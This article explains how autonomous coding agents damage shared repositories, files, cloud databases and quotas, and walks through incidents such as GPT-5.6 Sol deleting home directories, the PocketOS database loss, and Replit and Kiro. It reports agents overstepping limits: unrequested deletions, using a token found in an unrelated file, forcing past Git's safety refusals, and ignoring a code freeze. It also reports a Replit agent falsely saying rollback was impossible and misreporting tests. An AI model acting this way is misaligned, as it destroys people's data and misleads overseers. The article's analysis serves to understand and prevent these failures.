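# How autonomous software agents should treat shared repositories, files, cloud accounts and quotas

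## What agents share with other people, and what counts as leaving it intact

An autonomous software agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands and tool calls in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and operations staff use them to maintain servers and databases. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

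Much of what these agents work on is shared state, meaning anything an agent can change that other people, programs or agents rely on, such as a code repository, a database, a cloud account or a monthly allowance of computing time. Agents mishandle shared state in two ways. They destroy or alter things that nobody asked them to touch. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, lost its database and backups this way and had an outage of more than 30 hours. Agents also leave behind things they made for their own use, such as a rented server that nobody switches off.

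### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, runs the model's commands, holds its permissions and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the tools the model may call, a description of its file and network permissions, any standing instructions, the current folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a final message.

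One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. An agent that started a server on its tenth call may therefore have only a condensed record of it by its three-hundredth, which matters when the agent needs to shut the server down.

Every command an agent runs uses some credential, which determines what the agent can change. A command on a laptop usually has the permissions of the person logged in, and a call to a cloud provider carries a token, a string of characters that the provider accepts in place of a password. The agent's scope is the set of things the user's request authorises it to change, and this rarely matches what the credential allows. For example, someone who asks for a fix to one function will often have started the agent from an account that can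 delete the whole project.

A sandbox narrows that gap by using the operating system or a container to limit which files and networks a command can reach. But Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

### Four kinds of shared state

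A repository holds a software project's files and their history, which most programmers keep with Git. Git's documentation defines a commit as a single point in that history and a branch as a line of development, whose latest commit is its tip. The working tree consists of the files a programmer opens and edits, and it is "dirty" when it contains uncommitted changes. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* defines tracked files as those in the last commit plus any newly marked for the next one. All other files in the project folder are untracked, and Git keeps no version of them.

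After an accident, Git can almost always recover a commit, even one from a deleted branch, but work that nobody committed is probably gone for good, according to Git's *Undoing Things*. Kansas State University's *Staging and Committing* explains that the same is true of a deleted untracked file, because the repository has no saved version of it. The least protected work in a repository is therefore the newest, which is often what a colleague is still working on.

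Most projects also have a remote, a copy of the repository on another machine through which colleagues exchange their work. Fetching downloads new commits from the remote, and pushing uploads local ones. An ordinary push fails if the remote branch has commits that the local branch lacks. A forced push skips this check and can drop a colleague's commits from the shared branch.

A worktree is an extra working tree attached to the same repository, which lets a person or an agent have two branches open in two folders. According to the Git manual page (2025), worktrees share their branches and, by default, their configuration, so a branch that an agent deletes from one folder also disappears from the other. The simplest form of the command that adds a worktree also creates a branch. Users should remove the worktree when they have finished with it, but the branch stays until somebody deletes it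 separately.

Files elsewhere on a machine have no history unless someone has arranged backups, and the usual command for deleting them does not move them to a recycle bin. Documents, settings and stored passwords that an agent overwrites or deletes may therefore be unrecoverable. An agent can also stop running programs, including a server that a colleague is using. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring an agent's surroundings, groups files and running processes together as local state.

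Remote state is state that a service provider owns and that an agent can see and change only through the provider's interface. Cloud accounts and databases are examples. A cloud account contains resources, such as servers, storage volumes and databases, that the provider typically bills for as long as they exist. Companies usually keep several environments, each a full set of these resources. Production is the one that customers use, and staging is a copy for testing changes. If one token gives access to both, a command meant for staging can run on production. An organisation can lose its data, the backups of that data, and the availability of the service. It can also lose access, because revoking a token cuts off every program that depends on it. Some remote services offer neither snapshots nor an undo operation.

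Quotas are the least tangible of the four shared resources. A spending limit caps what an account may cost in a month, and a rate limit caps how many requests it may send in a minute. Build minutes are an allowance of time on the machines that compile and test a team's code. A research group may also share a fixed pool of processors. When an agent uses up one of these allowances, its colleagues' builds wait in a queue or a provider refuses their requests, even though the agent has deleted nothing. Often nothing on the screen shows the cause.

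### Counting what changed

We can define "leaving it intact" fairly exactly by comparing the items that existed before the task with those that exist after it, then checking the differences against what the user requested. An old item that changed or disappeared without a request is a collateral change, and a new item that nobody requested is a leftover. The agent has left shared state intact if it caused neither.

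Suppose a developer asks an agent to test a migration, a script that changes a database's structure, and to put a corrected script on a new branch if the test fails. The agent copies the staging database to avoid experimenting on the original. It opens one branch for trials and another for the correction, and starts a background process that fills the copy with sample records. It also discards an uncommitted edit of the developer's that prevented it from switching branches. When the test fails, the agent writes the correction and reports that it has finished.

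| Item | Before | After | Requested change | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch "main" | present | present | none | intact |
| Branch "invoices" | present | present | none | intact |
| Uncommitted edit to a tax file | present | gone | none | collateral change |
| Staging database | present | present | none | intact |
| Developer's test server | running | running | none | intact |
| Branch "migration-fix" | absent | present | create it | requested result |
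| Branch "migration-trial" | absent | present | none | leftover |
| Copy of the staging database | absent | present | none | leftover |
| Background process | absent | running | none | leftover |

Five items existed before the task and eight exist after it. The agent lost one old item and added four new ones, of which the developer wanted one. The task therefore caused one collateral change and left three unwanted items behind, though a casual reader of the agent's final message would call it a success.

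Cleaning up can make things worse. If the agent deletes every branch except "main" and "migration-fix", it removes a leftover but also destroys "invoices", so the count of collateral changes rises to two. The list of what exists afterwards does not show who made each item. The agent needs a creation record to know that, which is a list of everything it creates with enough detail to find and remove each item later.

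The method has some limitations. Colleagues keep working while an agent runs, so a before-and-after comparison will pick up their changes too, and the count should include only those the agent caused. Requests also leave some expected changes unstated. A user who asks for a new software library, for example, expects the project's list of library versions to change. Quotas fit the method if the remaining balance counts as an old item, but somebody then has to judge how much consumption the task reasonably required. The comparison also misses anything that happened in between, such as a ten-minute outage that ended before the second count. Research on side-effect penalties, which reduce an agent's reward in training for disturbing its surroundings, starts from a similar concern with unrequested change.

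### Three grades of reversibility

A discarded edit does less harm than a wiped customer archive, though each counts as one entry. How bad an entry is depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. It helps to separate changes into three grades: those someone can undo by restoring a saved copy, those that only a compensating action can reverse, and those that are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar division for agents and traces it to the saga pattern, a 1987 technique for long database operations that pairs each step with another that can cancel it.

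*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration from a saved copy. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The deleted "invoices" branch would normally meet these conditions, since git keeps its commits for a time. A log that records who changed a file, but not what the file contained, would fail the first condition.

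A compensating action is a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one that nobody can undo directly. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. A compensating action usually leaves some effect of the original in place. Terminating the copy of the staging database stops the charges but does not refund the hours already billed. When Waghmare and Sufi created and then deleted a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, a small database program, a harmless empty internal table remained.

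Irreversible changes include a settled payment, the loss of unique data without a backup, and the disclosure of a secret to someone who has read it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds the deletion of account archives. The discarded edit in the migration example is also irreversible, although it was probably the smallest item on the list. An irreversible change can matter less than a reversible one. A team may not mind losing an edit, yet spend a week recovering from an outage that it could fully repair.

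The grade depends on circumstances as well as on the command. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Text in a plain form field came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of them. The tests were small and used different automation methods, so they can't be used to rank the browsers, but they show that "close tab" can't have a single grade. In another test, the same researchers waited until a second person had changed a different paragraph of a file an agent had edited, and then restored the old copy. This erased the second person's work in all four versions of the test. An agent's edit that was safe to undo at first may therefore become unsafe to undo once someone else changes the file.

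Restoring local files can also cause problems when an agent has made both local and remote changes. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a report of its corrections on the local machine. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the database altered, so the machine no longer has a record of why the database was changed.

Even careful readers may assign different ratings. When Sufi rated a sample of agent tools on a five-level scale, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft list that accompanies the paper, and 67 were higher. Sufi was the only reviewer and mostly approved ratings proposed by an AI, so the review can't show which list is right. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions that anyone using such a scale has to make, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change and who can repair it.

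### How an agent differs from a script and from a person

Scripts have deleted the wrong files for decades, but someone could read a script before running it, and its commands are the same each time. An agent composes its commands as it goes, from a request in ordinary language. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask dangerous operations. A user who says "clean the folder" may mean a few temporary files, but `git clean -xfd`, one of the commands OpenAI lists, deletes every untracked file and folder, including the ones git is set to ignore, which often hold passwords and local settings. "Reset the branch" can become `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits to tracked files.

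OpenAI also found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. This is a concern for shared work, where agents are likely to come across other people's edits.

Human colleagues sometimes misinterpret vague requests too, but a colleague who is about to delete a folder often knows whose it is or can ask, and works slowly enough for others to object. An agent has only the information its prompt and tools supply, and, as Guo and colleagues observe, it may break a production environment before the user notices the mistake. Agents can also complete far more tasks. If one task in a thousand ended in serious damage, whoever performed it, a person who did five such tasks a day would cause an accident about once in 200 working days. A company whose agents completed 500 a day, many of them at the same time and in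 the same repositories, would have one about every other day.

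## Deleted files and lost work in repositories

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July 2026. Within days, people running it in Codex reported that it had deleted files nobody had asked it to touch. The most widely read account came from Matt Shumer, a technology investor. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer gave Codex a cleanup task on 10 July in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. A subagent, which is an agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a job, was reviewing the work when it ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. This command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and the folder was Shumer's home directory, where a user's documents and settings are stored. Shumer stopped the process, but it had already deleted most of the files.

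eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports a similar case. The model finished a task correctly for the developer Joey Kudish, then began an unrequested cleanup. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from the home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database.

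Users posted these first-hand reports on social media, some with screenshots. OpenAI then investigated and confirmed the main point.

### How a temporary home directory became the real one

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published a short explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on 16 July (Willison (2026)). The team had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had turned on full-access mode, in which the agent's commands run outside any sandbox with the user's own permissions, and automatic review, a check that rejects high-risk actions, was off. In these cases, the model tried to override the HOME variable to define a temporary directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake.

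An environment variable is a named piece of text that the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, passes to every program it starts. HOME contains the path of the user's home directory, where many programs keep their settings. As a precaution, developers often point HOME at an empty temporary folder before running a program that might disturb those settings. The danger comes afterwards, when the agent tries to remove the temporary folder by deleting "whatever HOME refers to".

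The short example below shows how that can go wrong. It is safe to run because `echo` only prints text. The dollar sign at the start of a line is the shell's prompt.

```
$ echo "$HOME"
/Users/ana
$ HOME=/tmp/trial sh -c 'echo "settings go to $HOME"'
settings go to /tmp/trial
$ echo "would delete $HOME"
would delete /Users/ana
```

The second command changes HOME for that command only. HOME has its old value again by the third command, so a real deletion there would remove Ana's home directory. Putting everything on one line doesn't help. `HOME=/tmp/trial echo "would delete $HOME"` also prints `/Users/ana`, because the shell fills in the value of HOME before it applies the override.

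Agents can also make this mistake in other ways. If the harness starts a fresh shell for each tool call, a variable set in one call no longer has that value in the next. A subagent with its own shell may never have had the temporary value. Shumer and Kudish both said a subagent carried out the deletion, which would fit that explanation, but Sottiaux called it only "an honest mistake" and did not say how HOME came to have the wrong value.

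The files disappear when a delete command receives the path of the real home directory. Clearing the HOME variable only erases a line of text from memory and deletes no files. Some press accounts confused the two, including Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, which says the model accidentally cleared the variable.

HOME is a particularly bad choice because it always has a valid value to fall back on. If the agent had stored the temporary path in a new variable, `trial_dir`, and then lost it, `rm -rf "$trial_dir"` would have received an empty path and deleted nothing. Even a new variable isn't a complete defence, since `rm -rf "$trial_dir"/*` becomes a command to delete everything from the top of the disk when the variable is empty.

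### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, had warned that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and could be careless with destructive actions, although the absolute rates were low. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model's work, especially on long tasks.

OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution about overwriting data, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training. On OpenAI's overwrite test, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. The test plants a user's changes in the workspace and checks whether the model overwrites them. A model could do well on it and still misjudge the path of a temporary folder, so Sol's good score was weak evidence that it would avoid the kind of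 deletion that followed.

In July, Sottiaux promised that OpenAI would update the developer message (its standing instructions to the model), steer more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Updating the developer message looks like a partial return to written cautions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI also said the deletions happened extremely rarely but should not happen even in unprotected mode. "A handful" of investigated reports can't establish a rate, because it leaves out users who never complained and the number of tasks that ended without trouble.

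Two news briefings relay OpenAI's fuller account from August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists three mitigations: an instruction to avoid reusing system variables such as HOME, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and additional reinforcement learning. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that deletion commands now verify their target before running, and that OpenAI closed a pathway that could turn on full-access mode unintentionally.

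Given that last fix, some of the affected users may not have knowingly switched off their protection, although the July statement could give the impression that they had. The briefings do not give a number.

The target check should help with a plain `rm` command, where the path is visible before the command runs. It is harder to apply when an agent writes a short Python program to delete files, because the path may not be set until the program runs. In either case, a sandbox that allowed writes only in the project folder would have blocked the deletion of a home directory.

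### Other paths that reached too far

Sol's mistake belongs to a wider group in which the agent meant to delete one thing but gave the path of something larger. In a simple example from December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude later found the command in the log, and Willison (2025) quotes it: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The `rm` command accepts any number of targets. The first three here are ordinary project folders, but the fourth, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home directory.

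On Windows, the cause is often a backslash, which separates the folders in a path but on its own means the top of the current drive. *CRITICAL BUG*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes how the agent in Antigravity, Google's programming environment, ran `rmdir /s /q \`, which began deleting the C: drive. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a Reddit user whose agent wrote a script to remove "pycache" folders, which hold temporary files that Python creates. A misplaced backslash made the script erase the drive.

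Users of earlier Codex models posted more cases in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One user asked the agent, running GPT-5.4, to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. It started deleting files across the whole C: drive instead, and the user noticed only when error messages appeared for files that Windows wouldn't let it remove. The user lost about 700 gigabytes. Another user asked Codex to move a project folder and lost neighbouring folders too, but had copies of the data on other devices. The command, which that user posted, put a path containing spaces inside two layers of quotation marks. The shell likely misread the nested quotation marks, split the path at the spaces and treated the pieces as separate targets.

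The problem was already familiar in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google's agentic AI wipes user's entire hard drive without permission* describes how a developer building a small app with Antigravity in "Turbo" mode lost the contents of a D: drive after a request to clear a cache, a store of temporary files. The developer posted a video as evidence.

None of these smaller cases is as well verified as the Sol deletions, which the model's developer investigated. Much of their technical detail also comes from the agents themselves, because users tend to ask an agent what happened right after the loss. If the agent quotes a command from the log, anyone with the log can check it. But the model generates its explanation of why it wrote the command afterwards, and that explanation may be wrong even if it sounds apologetic.

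### A deletion that followed a link

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarised TechRadar's report, so both articles rely on the developer's account alone.

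The agent was repairing software that analysed historical stock-options data. It completed most of the jobs successfully, but one involved rebuilding a test environment, and that environment contained junctions. A junction is an entry in a Windows folder that looks and behaves like a subfolder but leads to a folder somewhere else. Developers use junctions to let a test environment read a large collection of files without copying it. A simplified layout might be:

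```
project\
    records\                              the live files
    test-env\
        results.txt
        records  ->  project\records      (junction)
```

A recursive delete of `test-env` removes the files in the folder, does the same in each subfolder, and removes each folder once it is empty. When it reaches the junction at `test-env\records`, it should remove the link without touching the live folder it points to. According to SC Media UK, the program instead treated the junction as an ordinary folder and deleted everything in the live folder.

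Checking only a command's text can miss a deletion like this one. Every path in the command begins with `test-env`, so a text-based rule that limited deletions to the test environment would have allowed it. A reliable check has to work out where each path leads, including any links deeper in the directory tree that the command doesn't mention.

The deletion also happened too fast for anyone to intervene. The agent removed about 470 files a second, so a developer who was watching and reacted within five seconds would still have lost over 2,000. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, and the developer could not recover the file history. Other Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup.

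### Losses during renaming and moving

An agent can delete files even when its task doesn't involve deleting anything. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a full year of constitutional law lecture notes, according to *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026). Baude recovered the files from Dropbox and published the story as a warning.

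The incident comes from another personal account, less technical than the others, but it shows that people whose files are not in a repository are also at risk.

Moving files carries a similar risk. In July 2025 a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, reported losing files while the agent reorganised some folders. According to the user's reconstruction, the agent failed to create a new folder but carried on as though it existed. Each file it tried to move there was instead renamed to the missing folder's name, overwriting the previous one. A search for dangerous words such as "delete" would not have caught this. The agent could have prevented the loss by listing the new folder's contents before moving anything into it.

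### What the destructive Git commands remove

Git gives some protection against lost work, but only for work that someone has committed or staged. Staging a file with `git add` marks it for the next commit and stores a copy of its contents.

| Command | What it removes | What Git can recover |
|---|---|---|
| `git clean -xfd` | untracked files and folders, including ignored ones | nothing |
| `git reset --hard` | uncommitted edits to tracked files, and new files that someone has staged | staged versions, usually without their file names |
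| `git reset --hard` to an earlier commit | the same, and all later commits from the branch | the commits as well, usually for some weeks |
| `git push --force` | commits on the remote branch that the local branch lacks | the commits, if another copy of the repository still has them |
| `git branch -D` | a local branch, even if no other branch contains its work | the commits, usually for some weeks |
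| `git worktree remove --force` | an extra working tree, with any unsaved work in it | commits and staged versions |

Programmers normally find lost commits through the reflog, a local record of where each branch has pointed. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for abandoned commits for 30 days. The reflog covers only what has happened in that copy of the repository, so a forced push can be awkward to reverse. If an agent's forced push removes a colleague's commits that the agent's machine never downloaded, the agent's reflog won't list them. The colleague's machine probably still has them, but someone has to notice the loss and ask for them.

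`git clean -xfd` can do the most lasting damage, even though it leaves commits intact, because it deletes ignored files. Some of these, such as compiled code, are easy to regenerate, but stored passwords are not.

Most of these commands include an option that overrides a safety check. Git won't push over a colleague's commits, delete a branch whose work exists nowhere else, or remove a worktree containing uncommitted changes unless the user adds `--force` or its equivalent. By default, `git clean` also needs `-f` to delete anything, but `git reset --hard` gives no warning. When Git does refuse a command, the error message is often the agent's only sign that somebody's work is at risk, but an agent intent on finishing its task can easily treat the message as an obstacle to get around.

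OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a case from the company's own staff, in which a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, chose three others without asking, and force-removed worktrees on them. According to OpenAI's monitoring summary, Sol later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost. Git would have refused to remove any worktree containing uncommitted work if Sol had not used the force option.

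Deletions that go through a commit are much easier to repair. *When an Agent Deletes Itself* (Bob, 2026), a post on an autonomous agent's blog, describes how the agent staged 11,632 file deletions, about a quarter as many as in the September case, in a single commit while adding an unrelated feature. The deletions covered 1.3 million lines, nearly everything in its workspace. Its human operator, Erik, had to reset the repository by hand twice, but this was only an inconvenience because the earlier commits still contained the files.

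A repository's history is stored in a hidden folder called `.git`, usually inside the project folder. Deleting files outside `.git` leaves that history intact, but deleting files inside it as well can destroy both the project files and their earlier versions. Local commits therefore protect against a bad edit but not against deletion of the whole folder. To recover from that, the project needs a copy on another machine.

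### Branches deleted after a vague request

A remote copy does not protect work if the agent has permission to delete from it too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote repository, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and deleted them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

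Anthropic doesn't report how many branches the agent deleted or whether anyone restored them. The commits may well have survived in colleagues' copies. Still, the account is better evidence than a screenshot on social media, because the developer is describing a fault in its own product from its own records.

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of error. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared branch for its own. In overeager behaviour, it understands what the user wants but does more than the user would approve of. Anthropic counts the deleted branches as overeager. By these definitions, the deletion of the home directories was an honest mistake, since the model was trying to delete a temporary folder. Sottiaux also called it an honest mistake.

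The two cases need different remedies. Checking where the path led would have saved Shumer's files, because the agent would have found that it was not the folder it meant to delete. The same check would not have prevented the branch deletion, since the agent removed exactly the branches it had selected. The user had not agreed to that selection, and the agent could have shown them the list and asked which branches to remove.

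Real cases can combine both errors. Kudish's agent was overeager when it began a cleanup nobody had asked for, and mistaken when it passed on the wrong path. Avoiding either error would have saved the files.

### Why so many losses begin with tidying up

Most of these incidents began as attempts to tidy up. Shumer asked for a cleanup, and Kudish's agent started one unprompted. Other users wanted an agent to clear a cache, remove Python's temporary folders or delete unnecessary project files. Anthropic's user wanted fewer branches. Baude's renumbering and the Gemini CLI move are the clearest exceptions.

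Cleanup accounts for many of the known losses, but the reports can't show that it is riskier per attempt than other work. Agents issue most of their delete commands during cleanup, so accidental deletions would cluster there even if agents were very careful. People also rarely report the temporary folders that an agent removed correctly, so the number of successful cleanups is unknown.

There are still good reasons to expect agents to delete work that people need. People who ask an agent to tidy up usually describe what to remove with words like "old" or "unnecessary", and leave the agent to decide which items qualify. The agent can see from the last commit that a branch is old, but often can't tell from the repository whether a colleague still needs it. Deleting a whole folder is also easier than deleting only the right files, because it takes one line instead of many.

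Mistaken deletions are more likely because cleanup normally comes last, when the agent may have only a condensed record of what it created. A folder called `tmp-data` could be the agent's own scratch space or a colleague's only copy of last week's results.

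## Deleted databases, machines and cloud services

When an agent deletes a cloud database, the people who lose their records may be customers who have never heard of the agent, whereas deleting a file from a laptop mainly affects its owner. The most fully documented loss of this kind happened at PocketOS, the car-rental software company, because the company and its hosting provider each published an account. The two accounts disagree on several points.

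### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into a credential mismatch, presumably a password or key that did not match what some service expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage at Railway, the provider that hosted PocketOS's database.

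To do that, it needed a token that Railway would accept, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and a long identifier. The request did not mention staging or production, so anyone watching the screen would have had to look up the identifier to know which was about to be deleted. Railway's interface required no confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

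Wiping the volume also deleted all its backups, a known limitation listed in *Backups*, a page of Railway's documentation. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe kept billing them.

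### When it happened, and what came back

Published accounts disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane's post places it on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the day after Railway promoted a new service for agents. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* give the same date. Euronews implies 25 April, the day Crane published the post, as does Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Crane was there and wrote within about a day, so 24 April is almost certainly right.

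The figure of 30 hours covers only the time that had passed when Crane wrote the post. PocketOS was by then running again on three-month-old data, and the recent data came back later. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the announcement with Monday's date, perhaps because a message sent on Sunday evening in the United States would already carry Monday's date in Europe. Either way, the rental companies lacked their recent records for about two days.

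Railway appears to have recovered all the data, although Crane's original post described three months of reservations as gone. Some accounts don't reflect the recovery, including the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor that still refers to significant data loss. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and wrote that the customer had all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery, and ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that it included the more recent data. Crane had contacted lawyers and publicly attacked Railway only days earlier, so this confirmation is stronger evidence than Railway's own assurance.

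The data survived because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. Abdelwahab also wrote that the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. This suggests that some of them may still have existed, although Crane could not restore them.

Leib reports that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Crane had appealed to Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. Most of the two days therefore seems to have been spent getting the request to someone who could act on it.

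### Where the chain could have broken

The loss depended on several conditions, and removing almost any one of them would have prevented it or made it much smaller.

| Condition | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting storage | it would have reported the problem, and PocketOS would have lost nothing |
| A working token lay in a file the agent could read | the agent could not have sent a valid request |
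| The token covered the production volume | Railway would have refused the request |
| The interface asked for no confirmation from a person | Crane could have seen what the volume was and stopped the deletion |
| The interface deleted the volume at once | Crane could have cancelled the deletion afterwards |
| The backups went with the volume | Crane could have restored a recent copy after a shorter outage |

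Railway already gave customers 48 hours to cancel when they deleted a volume through its web dashboard. The agent's request went to an older programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface and to the backups.

Crane's post describes every Railway token as all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could create tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the process had not made the choice obvious and that Crane had got the broadest kind. They disagreed partly because Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to production would have suited Crane's purpose but still let the agent delete the production volume.

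Some social media users blamed Crane for giving an agent so much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to ACS. That distinction is real but offers little protection, because an agent that can read a person's files can use any password or token in them that still works. Its actual permissions therefore include everything those credentials allow.

### Replit and the code freeze

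In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app by describing it in ordinary language to an agent at the programming service Replit. The agent already had access to the app's live data, and on the ninth day it destroyed the production database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

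Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr found that Replit offered no way to enforce one, so the agent's commands still ran.

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) identifies the command as `npm run db:push`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "db:push". Such scripts usually change a database's structure to match the program's code, which can involve dropping tables. Programmers routinely run them on test databases. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used one database for preview, testing and production. SaaStr had assumed that they were separate. The command therefore reached real records, when in a separate test database it might have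 deleted only a few sample ones.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Heise online reports that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr says he had spent 100 hours on the app before the deletion. Since the records were recovered, the figure is better read as the amount of work at risk.

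SaaStr and much of the press called the agent's statement a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent did not have access to the right internal documents. It may have made up an answer about a feature it had no information on. That would not explain all of its behavior, since LatestLY also reports that the agent invented 4,000 fictional users and misreported test results. But the reason for the statement hardly matters to someone trying to recover data. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's claim.

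Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Replit also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost a service for hours without losing any data. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

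The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report that cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a common repair in cloud work and does no harm on a test copy, but on a live system it leaves customers without service until the rebuild is finished.

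Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

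These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny in its statements that Kiro deleted the environment. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer and that no second person had to approve the change, which fits Amazon's complaint about access controls. The argument is mostly about which condition to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but the role only made the deletion possible. Amazon would also need to show that an engineer facing the same problem would plausibly have chosen to delete a live system, and it does not address that in its reply.

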